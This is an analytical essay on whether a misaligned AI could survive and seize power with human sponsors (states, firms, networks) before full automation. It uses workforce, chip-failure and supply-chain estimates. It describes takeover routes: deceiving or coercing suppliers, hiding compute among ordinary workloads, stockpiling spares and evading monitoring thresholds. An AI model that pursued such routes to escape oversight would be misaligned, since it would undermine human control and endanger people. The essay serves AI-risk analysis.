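# Could a Misaligned AI Rely on Human Allies Instead of Full Automation?

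## Why might an AI not need full automation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on machines that people build, power, cool and repair. This dependence is a common reason for doubting AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems could seize control of the world from humanity. The argument is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could not turn on people until it had automated everything they do for it. As early as 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this conjecture with an evolutionary model.

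The doubt is weaker if some people would keep helping a misaligned AI. A *sponsor* is a state, firm or group of people that keeps supplying such an AI with labour, materials or protection. A sponsor could provide what the AI had not yet automated.

### What an AI runs on

Large AI models run in data centres, buildings that house racks of computers called servers. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy demand from AI* reports that servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity on average. Cooling uses from 7% at efficient large sites to over 30% at less efficient ones, and batteries and generators provide backup power during outages. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put global data centre consumption at 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 and projected that it would roughly double by 2030, to about 3% of global electricity demand. By 2027,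 a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove.

The hardware also breaks. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many faults needing repair by the vendor. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that, at current rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half hour. Software can work around a dead part for a while, but eventually someone has to replace it. Skilled staff are already scarce. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that more than half of the operators who responded had trouble filling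 open jobs.

Replacing equipment depends on much more of the economy. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years and describes the supply chain behind it as one of the most complicated ever created. Each step has only a few key firms, in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it on the job. Power equipment has bottlenecks too, and the IEA notes that some of it depends on a small number of producers, notably in China.

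Losing these inputs would affect a data centre at different speeds. A data centre without electricity stops when its backup fuel runs out, and one without repair crews deteriorates over months. One that lacked only new chips could run for years, with fewer and fewer working machines.

### Self-sufficient AI

An AI would stop needing human labour to survive only if machines took over all of this work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed that point as a forecasting milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She defines a *self-sufficient AI* population as a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if its AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even "if every human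 being suddenly dropped dead".

To be self-sufficient, an AI population has to grow as well as keep itself running. Better software could fit more copies onto the same hardware for a time, but further growth would mean mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips and building power stations. Deployment counts as well as ability, so if people still ran the power plants, the population might not yet be self-sufficient, even if AI could run them through robots.

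Later in 2026, Cotra proposed a finer scale in Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that removing all the humans from any major sector would still cut its output by 100%, since tractors, for example, stand idle without farm workers. She calls the point at which machines alone could first produce anything *adequacy*. *Parity* comes when losing the AI would slow a sector more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Bare self-sufficiency comes well before supremacy, so a barely self-sufficient AI population could survive without people but still lose most of its output if they left. Human help would therefore remain valuable for some time after it stopped being essential.

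A single AI also might not control everything that machines run. A *fragment* is the set of data centres, factories, robots and other parts of an automated economy that one AI system or group of cooperating systems controls. A fragment might contain power plants and robots but no chip factory, so a sponsor would have to obtain chips for it.

### The sceptical argument

The argument that full automation must come first has three steps:

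1. A misaligned AI needs human labour and goods to keep running.
2. Humans would withhold these from an AI that was hostile to humanity.
3. The AI must therefore automate everything it needs before it can defy humanity.

AI Impacts makes the fullest version of this argument, in response to a scenario in which an AI kills everyone at once. Such an attack would also destroy the AI, because the power grid and the chip industry would fail without their workers. The AI might believe it could rebuild them, but if it had long-term goals, it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. If it practised first, people could notice, since it is much easier to spot an AI manufacturing semiconductors or running its own grid than one lying about its goals. AI Impacts accepts that none of this would restrain an AI without long-term goals, though such an AI would also have less reason to seize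 power.

An AI that depends on human labour has a strong reason not to exterminate humanity suddenly. But that dependence rules out other kinds of defiance only if every group that could keep the AI running refuses to help. States, firms and individuals decide separately whether to sell electricity, repair a server or guard a building. Even if most of humanity refused, the AI could keep running with help from a single group able to provide what it cannot provide for itself.

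The difference also appears in formal models. In most of the results in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) treats humans as a single bargaining party, which has leverage for as long as the AI depends on its cooperation. He also considers several identical groups, any of which could sell the AI what it needs. Because the AI can then replace any supplier that refuses, the suppliers undercut one another until each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. Suppliers keep their leverage only at a *chokepoint*, an input that the AI can get from just one supplier or from suppliers who act together. The model assumes that the groups are willing to sell at some price, which may not be true of real groups.

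Sceptics can answer that no group of human allies would be sufficient. AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or persuade the people with the relevant skills until it acquired those skills itself, and replies that it would need all of them, across many countries and perhaps many ideologies. If every large bloc controls some indispensable step in chip production, the smallest sufficient group might be most of the industrial world. This objection is serious, but it depends on how supply chains work and how many people the AI would need, and guesses at that number range from thousands to tens of millions. The objection is also weaker because chips last a long time. A sponsor with a large stock of GPUs, and the power and technicians to run them, could do without the factories for several years.

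### Extinction and takeover

Human extinction is the one outcome that would firmly require AI systems to be self-sufficient. If they killed everyone before they could sustain themselves, they would, as Cotra puts it, be taking themselves down too. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, started out more sceptical but identified the same requirement. His team tried to work out how an AI could exterminate humanity through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he wrote that the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without humans once society began to collapse. So even in this account, the AI would rely on human help before it became self-sufficient.

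Seizing power may not require full automation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future but people may survive and prosper. A disempowered population can still staff power stations. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, argued in its reply to RAND that humanity would probably not regain control once it had lost it, so the AI would be in no hurry to finish whatever it had planned. If so, the AI could complete automation after the takeover.

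Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI systems might operate before full automation. He supposes that a large population of them coordinates against humanity, and asks how it could avoid being switched off. He suggests they could set up a headquarters, with servers and factories on property that human allies own or rent, or on territory that the AI systems defend themselves or with a government's help. From there they could earn money, buy computing power and recruit more people. At the outset, they would need only enough weapons and allies to make others hesitate to attack, not enough to defeat the world. Karnofsky likens this to the position of many small countries today. Small countries hold territory without making their own chips or turbines. The essay is speculative and relies heavily on the premise that AI systems across the world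 would cooperate, but the early stages it describes do not depend on full automation.

### Four kinds of supplier

People could keep an AI running without sharing its goals, and some could do so without knowing that they were.

*Knowing allies* understand that the AI is acting against its developers' wishes and help it anyway. Karnofsky suggests that an AI could win them over with valuable inventions or promises of better treatment once it was in charge, and a government that other states shun might have its own reasons to accept an offer.

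*Paid workers* do a job for a wage and may not care who the employer is. A small market for such work already exists on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and lets AI agents hire people for physical errands such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending events, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). These sign-ups suggest that plenty of people do not mind taking instructions from software, but they do not show how many would actually do the work, and errands are much simpler than jobs such as maintaining a gas turbine.

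The claim that humans would withhold their help fails for another reason with *deceived suppliers*, who believe they are serving an ordinary customer. In Karnofsky's examples, an AI's purchases of server time look like those of a trading firm, a company sees every sign that its AI systems are working hard for it, and factory staff don't know that the AI can take control of the robots they build.

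*Coerced suppliers* act under threat. Karnofsky mentions political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. If they complied, the AI would also gain the labour of people who work under them. Cotra raised both coercion and willing defection in a 2026 debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). She thinks a few coerced people or defectors would become a very salient danger if the number of workers an AI needed fell to thousands or hundreds.

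One arrangement could involve several of these groups. If a government made a pact with an AI, its leaders would be knowing allies, while power station crews would keep working for wages and foreign firms might sell the government spare parts without learning where they went. Far fewer people would have to agree to the pact than work for it. If the pact were exposed, deceived suppliers could quickly become opponents, whereas the leaders would learn nothing new.

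### How long the help would have to last

An AI's reliance on people could be *temporary*, ending when the AI becomes self-sufficient, or *permanent*, with people remaining part of its economy indefinitely. Most writers on takeover expect it to be temporary. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that humans are useful for many things but are not the best solution to most of them, so a far more capable AI would find replacements. Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it from his model, that an AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. He allows that dependence need not end if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

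In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that share the same technology can fail together, and humans then restore them. While AI systems depend on this help, natural selection can favour those that benefit people, provided that people direct their help to those systems. That advantage can disappear once AI systems learn to restore themselves. If they never do, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population, and under the model's assumptions AI cannot drive humans extinct, though this does not guarantee that people do well.

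A temporary sponsor would need to support the AI only until it became self-sufficient, and forecasts of when that might happen differ widely. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens in the next 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. Both forecasts are personal judgements.

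Much of the disagreement is about robots. Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots come close to matching human hands in dexterity, or human bodies in durability and repair cost. Once there is a good prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce the hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots needed. He also worries that chip workers have knowledge that isn't written down. Cotra believes the robots' "brains" are the larger obstacle, that AI progress will remove it, and that the profits from expanding chip production will pay for the automation.

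Cotra and Lee disagree less about an AI with willing human workers. Cotra asked about an AI population that directed unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee rejected her figure of a thousand workers as far too low, but agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively. He added that he hoped people would not put up with it. His slower timetable for robots therefore gives little reassurance about an AI that has a sponsor, though it means the sponsor would have to support the AI for longer. If GPUs last five to seven years, an AI that broke with its developers today would need humans to make one or two more generations of chips to reach Cotra's ten-year mark, and seven to ten more generations to reach Lee's median.

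## How many people would have to keep working for it?

Nobody has counted the people who keep today's AI systems running. In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guessed tens of millions, and Lee accepted that figure. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain, work out how many of its workers the AI systems could lose without harm, and track that number over time.

The number of workers an AI needs determines what kind of sponsor would be enough. Tens of millions would take the labour force of a large country, while a hundred thousand could come from one big company and a few thousand from a single large factory. Cotra starts to worry about defectors and coerced workers at around a few thousand, when an AI could rely on a tiny minority of humanity.

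### Where tens of millions would come from

Very few of these people work in data centres. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* puts a data centre's permanent staff at 50 to 400. Google expects to employ 200 at a 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City, according to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, says the figure is typically more than a thousand per site, but he is a senior vice president at Oracle, which has an interest in promising local jobs.

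The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, which is an average of 55 gigawatts. At Google's ratio of 0.4 workers per megawatt, roughly 22,000 people could run them all. Smaller and older sites probably need more staff per megawatt, but even ten times as many people would be only 220,000.

Chip factories employ only a small share of the tens of millions. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has about 83,000 employees, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, and many of them work on chips for phones and other products. Most of the tens of millions must therefore work earlier in the supply chain, in mines, chemical plants, power companies, transport and construction, or provide food and housing for all these workers.

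The number of people needed depends partly on how they are counted. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) estimates that data centres could come to account for 2% of world demand for copper and for silicon. One could therefore say that 2% of copper miners work for data centres, but a mine cannot run with 2% of its crew. Counting only the labour that goes into AI gives a much smaller number than counting everyone who has to turn up for work, and Cotra and Lee did not say which they meant.

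The number of people needed also depends on how much AI there is to sustain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the amount of text OpenAI's computers could generate in a day with the amount its model GPT-5 would need to generate to do a day of human work. The median estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a very wide margin of error. A misaligned AI might manage with far fewer copies of itself, but its need for people would not shrink in proportion. With half as many data centres, it would need about half as many technicians, but it would still need a whole chip factory to make half as many chips.

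### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Cotra's idea of directing unskilled people through cameras and earpieces would reduce the number of people needed, because the AI would supply the skill and people would supply only the labour. In the version she put to Lee, millions of robots would do most of the physical work and a few thousand people would do the rest, as in highly automated factories where someone still picks things up and puts them down.

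Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect something similar in the ordinary economy before robots take over physical work. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them individually in real time and coordinate large projects. In what they call a rough research note, they estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, a factor of three from running organisations better, and a factor of two from people moving from office work into manual work.

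Only the first two factors reduce the number of people needed for a given amount of output. Together they would cut it by a factor of six, from 20 million workers to a little over 3 million. On these figures, better direction alone would not get an AI down to a few thousand people, and robots would have to do the remaining work.

Lee accepted the idea in principle but argued against so small a number. If an AI needed only a thousand bodies, he said, it could use a thousand bad robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them, so human bodies would be valuable to it only if it needed a lot of them. He first estimated tens of millions, but later said he did not know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

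People could also help remotely. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) compares full, remote and no human support for 21 technologies that an AI would need to maintain itself. It concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at the current level of technology, and that human help could greatly shorten this. However, its difficulty ratings came from chatbots, so they are weak evidence of how hard the engineering would be.

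### Tacit knowledge

Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of people needed could fall. One reason is *tacit knowledge*, the unwritten skill of chip workers. Lee imagines that every worker in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. The blogger dnhkng goes further in *The Silicon Leash*, listing this knowledge among the constraints that even a superintelligent AI could not design its way around.

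Cotra replies that automating chip workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies will train AI systems on what those workers know. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee thinks factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, which leaves people with the faults and repairs that are hardest to learn from a book.

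TSMC's expansion into Arizona is a partial test of how many existing workers a chipmaker must move to start a new factory. Its first factory there began production in 2024 and employed 3,000 people, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). TSMC used workers from Taiwan as well as manuals and local recruits, as the title of Tom's Hardware's *50 percent of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan* indicates, but it did not need to move its whole workforce. If the same share applied to all 3,000 workers, about 1,500 came from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC increases Arizona internships to feed its Phoenix fabs* also describes an Arizona apprenticeship programme with a 15-week course to certify factory technicians.

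The 1,500 experienced people could not have done this alone, because the factory relied on the rest of TSMC and its suppliers. Still, the case suggests that tacit knowledge makes certain workers hard to replace, but it doesn't imply that an AI would need millions of them. Lee's thought experiment removes everyone who knows how to do the job, whereas a sponsor might have some of those people on its side. They would be especially useful to an AI that directed workers through earpieces, since it could only pass on instructions it knew.

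### Distant sites and the last 1%

Lee's other objections are about where the remaining work has to be done. If an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, he says, someone has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles or get into crawl spaces to connect cables. These jobs might take little time in total, but nobody can do them all from one town.

This objection applies more strongly to the world economy than to a single fragment. An AI that needs only a small amount of copper can get it from one mine, or buy several years' supply in advance. But it still needs at least one source for every material and part, and a modern chip factory uses a great many. Shrinking the AI population therefore reduces the number of mines it needs more easily than the number of different materials it needs.

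The last 1% of a job can be as hard to automate as the last site. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a task, hire a person to do the rest, and then expand this setup. He compares this with the self-driving car company Waymo. Ten years ago, its software handled about 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

Automation can remove most of the work of dealing with failures in a data centre, but still leave repairs to human technicians. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system for training AI on a cluster of about 2,000 specialised chips. Its software recovered from most hardware failures without an operator, and the longest uninterrupted job grew from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. But how soon a broken machine came back into service depended mainly on when outside technicians could repair it.

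### An illustrative calculation

Some invented figures show how these objections are related. Suppose that sustaining an AI population takes 20 million jobs. Automating 99% of the work would leave jobs for 200,000 people, and automating 99.99% would leave jobs for 2,000.

Now suppose that the work takes place at 3,000 mines, power stations, factories and other sites. If each needs five people present at all times, and covering the whole week takes four shifts, the minimum is:

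3,000 sites × 5 people × 4 shifts = 60,000 people

The AI needs at least as many people as the larger of the two numbers. Up to 99.7% automation, that is the number needed to do the remaining work. Beyond that, further automation lowers the minimum only if it removes the last people from a site. Cotra's few thousand and Lee's much larger figure can both seem reasonable because Cotra is thinking mainly about how much work would be left, and Lee about how many places it would be in.

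An AI could lower the minimum by changing how it used people. If it needed only 100 sites, the minimum would fall to 2,000 people. If each site needed its crew for only one week in ten, a crew could look after ten sites, and 6,000 people could cover all 3,000 sites. Travelling crews would work for planned maintenance, but less well for a power station that might fail at any moment. With a store of spare parts, the AI could also do without the sites that made them until the store ran out.

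### How long could it run on stockpiled parts?

Keeping existing machines running takes far fewer people than replacing them or building more. How long an AI could put off replacing its chips depends on how quickly they fail.

The better evidence suggests that AI chips in heavy use can last longer than three years, the maximum often claimed. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traced that claim to a social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect, probably from a paid interview. Google has reported running eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server containing Nvidia's A100, a GPU that went into production in 2020. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave plans to keep A100s in use through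 2029. These companies benefit if people believe their hardware lasts, so failure records are more useful than their statements.

One of the longest records of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years until 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses data on 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220 (22%, or roughly 3–4% a year) had one of two serious faults. Both faults often led to the GPU being replaced, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). Cooling made a large difference, and GPUs at the top of the cabinets, where the air was warmer, failed sooner. Goedecke found that over 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, survival was still above 90% in the best positions but only a little over 60% in the worst, so losses can speed up as chips age.

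Newer GPUs use more power and may fail more often than Titan's did. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Meta. A training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and faults in GPUs or their memory caused about a third of them. Assuming eight GPUs per server, a little over 3% of GPUs would have such a fault each year. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta had a failure every 18 minutes, which would mean about 9% a year if GPU and memory faults caused the same share of failures. Some of these faults may have been temporary, so the share of GPUs that Meta lost for good was probably lower.

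*ReviveMoE* cites a much higher failure rate at IBM, 2–5% a month, but this covers hardware failures in general, including many that the vendor could repair. It is more useful for estimating what might happen if nobody repaired anything.

The table applies these rates to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, assuming that each rate stays constant and that spare GPUs do not deteriorate in storage.

| GPUs lost | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years | Spares to keep 100,000 running for 10 years |
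|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 30,000 |
| 9% a year | 62% | 39% | 90,000 |
| 2% a month | 30% | 9% | 240,000 |
| 5% a month | 5% | Under 1% | 600,000 |

At the two lower rates, an AI could run for ten years without new chips and still have 39% to 74% of its original GPUs. With enough spares, it could stay at full capacity. AI Impacts' estimate that a GPU lasts five to seven years may therefore be too short for an AI mainly concerned with survival. At the two higher rates, most of the GPUs would fail within five years, so a repair crew could be more useful to the AI early on than a chip factory.

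The store would also need storage drives, network switches and cables, which caused almost 10% of the interruptions in Meta's job, as well as spare pumps, batteries and transformers. All these parts would be useless without fuel for the power station.

Companies often replace chips long before they break. Cloud companies used to assume a life of about six years, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI's US$400 billion problem* (2025). Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip is no longer worth running once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output would sell for. An AI trying to survive would not need to make a profit, but it would still have to compete. Goedecke cites figures suggesting that Nvidia's B100 does five times as much work as an A100 for twice the power. An AI with only old chips could keep going for years while its rivals pulled further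 ahead.

Going by the staffing figures, a fragment made up of one large data centre, its own power station and a good store of parts might need between several hundred and a few thousand workers. This rough estimate leaves out guards and the people who supply fuel and food. Still, it implies that the few thousand workers Cotra worries about may be enough to keep a modest AI population running for some years, though not to replace its chips or expand it.

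### Building more

Expanding the AI's computing capacity would take many more people. Lightcast estimates that building a data centre takes 1,000 to 10,000 workers, and Built In reports that a one-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, took 6,400. Industry leaders increasingly see labour as a limit on expansion, alongside chips and power, according to CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*. Chip factories need thousands more workers. According to Axios, TSMC expects to employ 6,000 people in Phoenix once it has three factories there. That figure excludes workers at the companies that supply its machines and chemicals.

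An AI that relied on human builders would also grow more slowly than one that did not. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. If another AI reached full automation first, a sponsor with tens of thousands of construction workers would soon fall behind.

### Could an AI make chips more simply?

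The number of people it takes to make a new chip may reflect cost more than necessity. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a minimal chip supply chain could be far simpler than the existing one, which companies have optimised to make chips cheaply. His example is lithography, the step that puts the circuit pattern onto the silicon. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print a large pattern quickly but requires some of the most complicated machines ever built. A beam of electrons can draw even finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but it draws them bit by bit, which is far too slow for a commercial factory. An AI that could not get EUV machines might instead fill warehouses covering a square kilometre with millions of electron-beam machines, which no company would do.

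Byrnes also thinks an AI would have plenty of time to do this. He imagines that every human dies at once, leaving behind a very capable AI that runs on one chip and has a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The AI could use its robots to collect chips and panels from homes and data centres and to build more robots. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips perhaps decades, so it would not need to make new ones for a long time.

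One critic replied that the robots, panels and chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The electricity grid would fail within days. Even if the AI survived, it would have so little computing power that rebuilding industry might take hundreds or thousands of years. When Byrnes pointed out that his AI did not use the grid, the critic accepted that it could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty.

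The reply is right about the grid, but the records from Titan and Meta do not support it on chips, most of which last for years. It is more convincing about robots. Lee makes a similar point when he imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. But a sponsor could solve this part of the problem most easily, because an AI with human allies would have people from the start who could repair its robots or do the work without them.

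But Byrnes's example covers only one step of chipmaking. An AI would also need very pure silicon, specialised chemicals and a reliable way to combine hundreds of steps. Hobbyists have shown that the basic process can be done on a tiny scale. Backlist's *Building functional DRAM in a backyard shed* reports that one hobbyist made a 20-bit memory with homemade tools. Slashdot's *This 22-Year-Old Builds Semiconductors in His Parents' Garage* reports that another, Sam Zeloof, was working towards a chip comparable to Intel's first microprocessor. That microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, whereas a modern AI chip has tens of billions.

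Simpler machines would not necessarily mean fewer workers. If a plant had a million electron-beam machines and each needed an hour of maintenance a month, maintenance alone would take more than 6,000 full-time workers. But they would all be at the same site, repeating a limited set of tasks that an AI could explain through an earpiece. A supply chain like this would suit an AI with thousands of unskilled helpers better than one with a few dozen experts, provided the AI could get the process to work on a scale nobody has tried.

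## Which states, firms or groups could supply enough?

Besides workers, a sponsor would have to provide a misaligned AI with land, electricity, chips, repair skills, raw materials, money and protection from attack. A great power, an isolated state, a company and a scattered network of individuals could each supply some of these. China and North Korea are useful examples of the two kinds of state because their resources differ so much, though there is no evidence that either intends to sponsor a misaligned AI.

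Analysts often measure computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a GPU that first shipped in 2022.

### A great power: China

China has the land, labour, money, electricity and armed forces to support a very large AI population. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that China added more than eight times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States in 2025. China imports much of its copper ore, but data centres need only a small share of the copper a country uses, and the government could give them priority in an embargo.

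Chips are China's weak point. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even this output depends on foreign parts. AI chips work best with *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and Chinese companies are only beginning to make it in quantity. They stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

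China also depends on foreign lithography machines. American controls keep out the most advanced ones, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Heffernan notes that the Dutch company ASML still sells some older machines in China, and that a Chinese machine announced in 2023 has never entered use. He also cites an estimate that only 26% of the 7-nanometre chips from SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. A complete embargo would stop deliveries of new machines and could cut off parts and servicing for those already in China.

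The shortage of chips is visible at Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts Horinger's capacity at only 7% of that of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, and identifies chips rather than electricity as the bottleneck. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make.

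Even so, China could probably keep a large AI population running under a complete embargo. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chinese customers use about 1 million of these remotely in foreign data centres, and an embargo could cut off that access at once. The other 3.6 million would shrink by roughly 110,000 to 320,000 a year at the 3–9% failure rates estimated earlier from Titan and Meta.

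Huawei could replace many of these losses. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Huawei can make about 120,000 H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM. It could make about 500,000 if it also kept producing a chip that uses slower memory, which Chinese suppliers can probably provide. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about 1 million a year by 2028. On these rough numbers, China could sustain its existing capacity and then expand it slowly, as long as its chipmaking machines kept working.

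But survival and slow growth might not be enough if the AI had rivals. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Chinese chips are harder to use for training new models than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train one on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

### An isolated state: North Korea

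North Korea has territory, coal, a labour force of millions and nuclear weapons. But its electricity supply is poor, and it would have to import every AI chip, along with most of the network switches, cooling equipment and spare parts.

A small AI population could still fit in North Korea. If power and cost scaled as at Horinger, a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts for its computers and cost about $790 million. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers worth about $40 million into China, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. If each server held eight chips, 10,000 chips would cost nearly $700 million at that price. North Korea could plausibly raise that much. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in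 February 2025.

If the data centre lost 3–9% of its chips a year, it would need 3,000 to 9,000 spares to stay at full capacity for a decade. The country has more than enough people to staff it, but few would have repaired such machines before, so the AI would have to teach them.

North Korea could therefore keep the AI running for perhaps ten years without imports, but it could not help the AI grow. Growth would require a steady supply of smuggled chips, most obviously through China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes an existing network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge. Such ties could help an isolated sponsor acquire skills and equipment, but they would also give its partners some control over how large the AI could become.

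### A company

A leading AI company would start with much better hardware than North Korea and would have more of it at a single site than most countries have in total. If Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about a third of the capacity that the Institute for Progress estimates is inside China. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Leading AI companies also have money, engineers and contracts with chip suppliers.

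A company cannot stop its own government from cutting off its electricity, freezing its bank accounts and arresting its staff. A one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI, so it cannot run for long on backup generators. Its own gas turbines would help only while someone kept supplying gas. Once the government acted, the company might be able to keep the AI running for a few days.

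A company could support a misaligned AI's rapid growth at first. Satellite photographs can reveal a data centre's cooling towers but not what its chips are calculating. The AI could run among millions of ordinary jobs, and the company could buy more chips without arousing suspicion. The company might also have to deceive other companies, because the company that runs an AI does not always own the data centre. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data centre Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

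A company could also look for a government willing to protect it. That would solve the problem of jurisdiction, but the government would then also become a sponsor, and its resources would determine how long the AI could last.

### A scattered network

A network of paid or sympathetic individuals would have no large site to lose. Its members could host computers in offices, workshops and rented server rooms, and buy replacements as ordinary customers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit such a network by banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

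Groups of that size could be very useful to a network. A group with sixteen H100s would have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. The chips would draw around 20 kilowatts, which would be conspicuous in a flat but not in a small factory. A network with 625 such groups would have 10,000 chips, which would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices.

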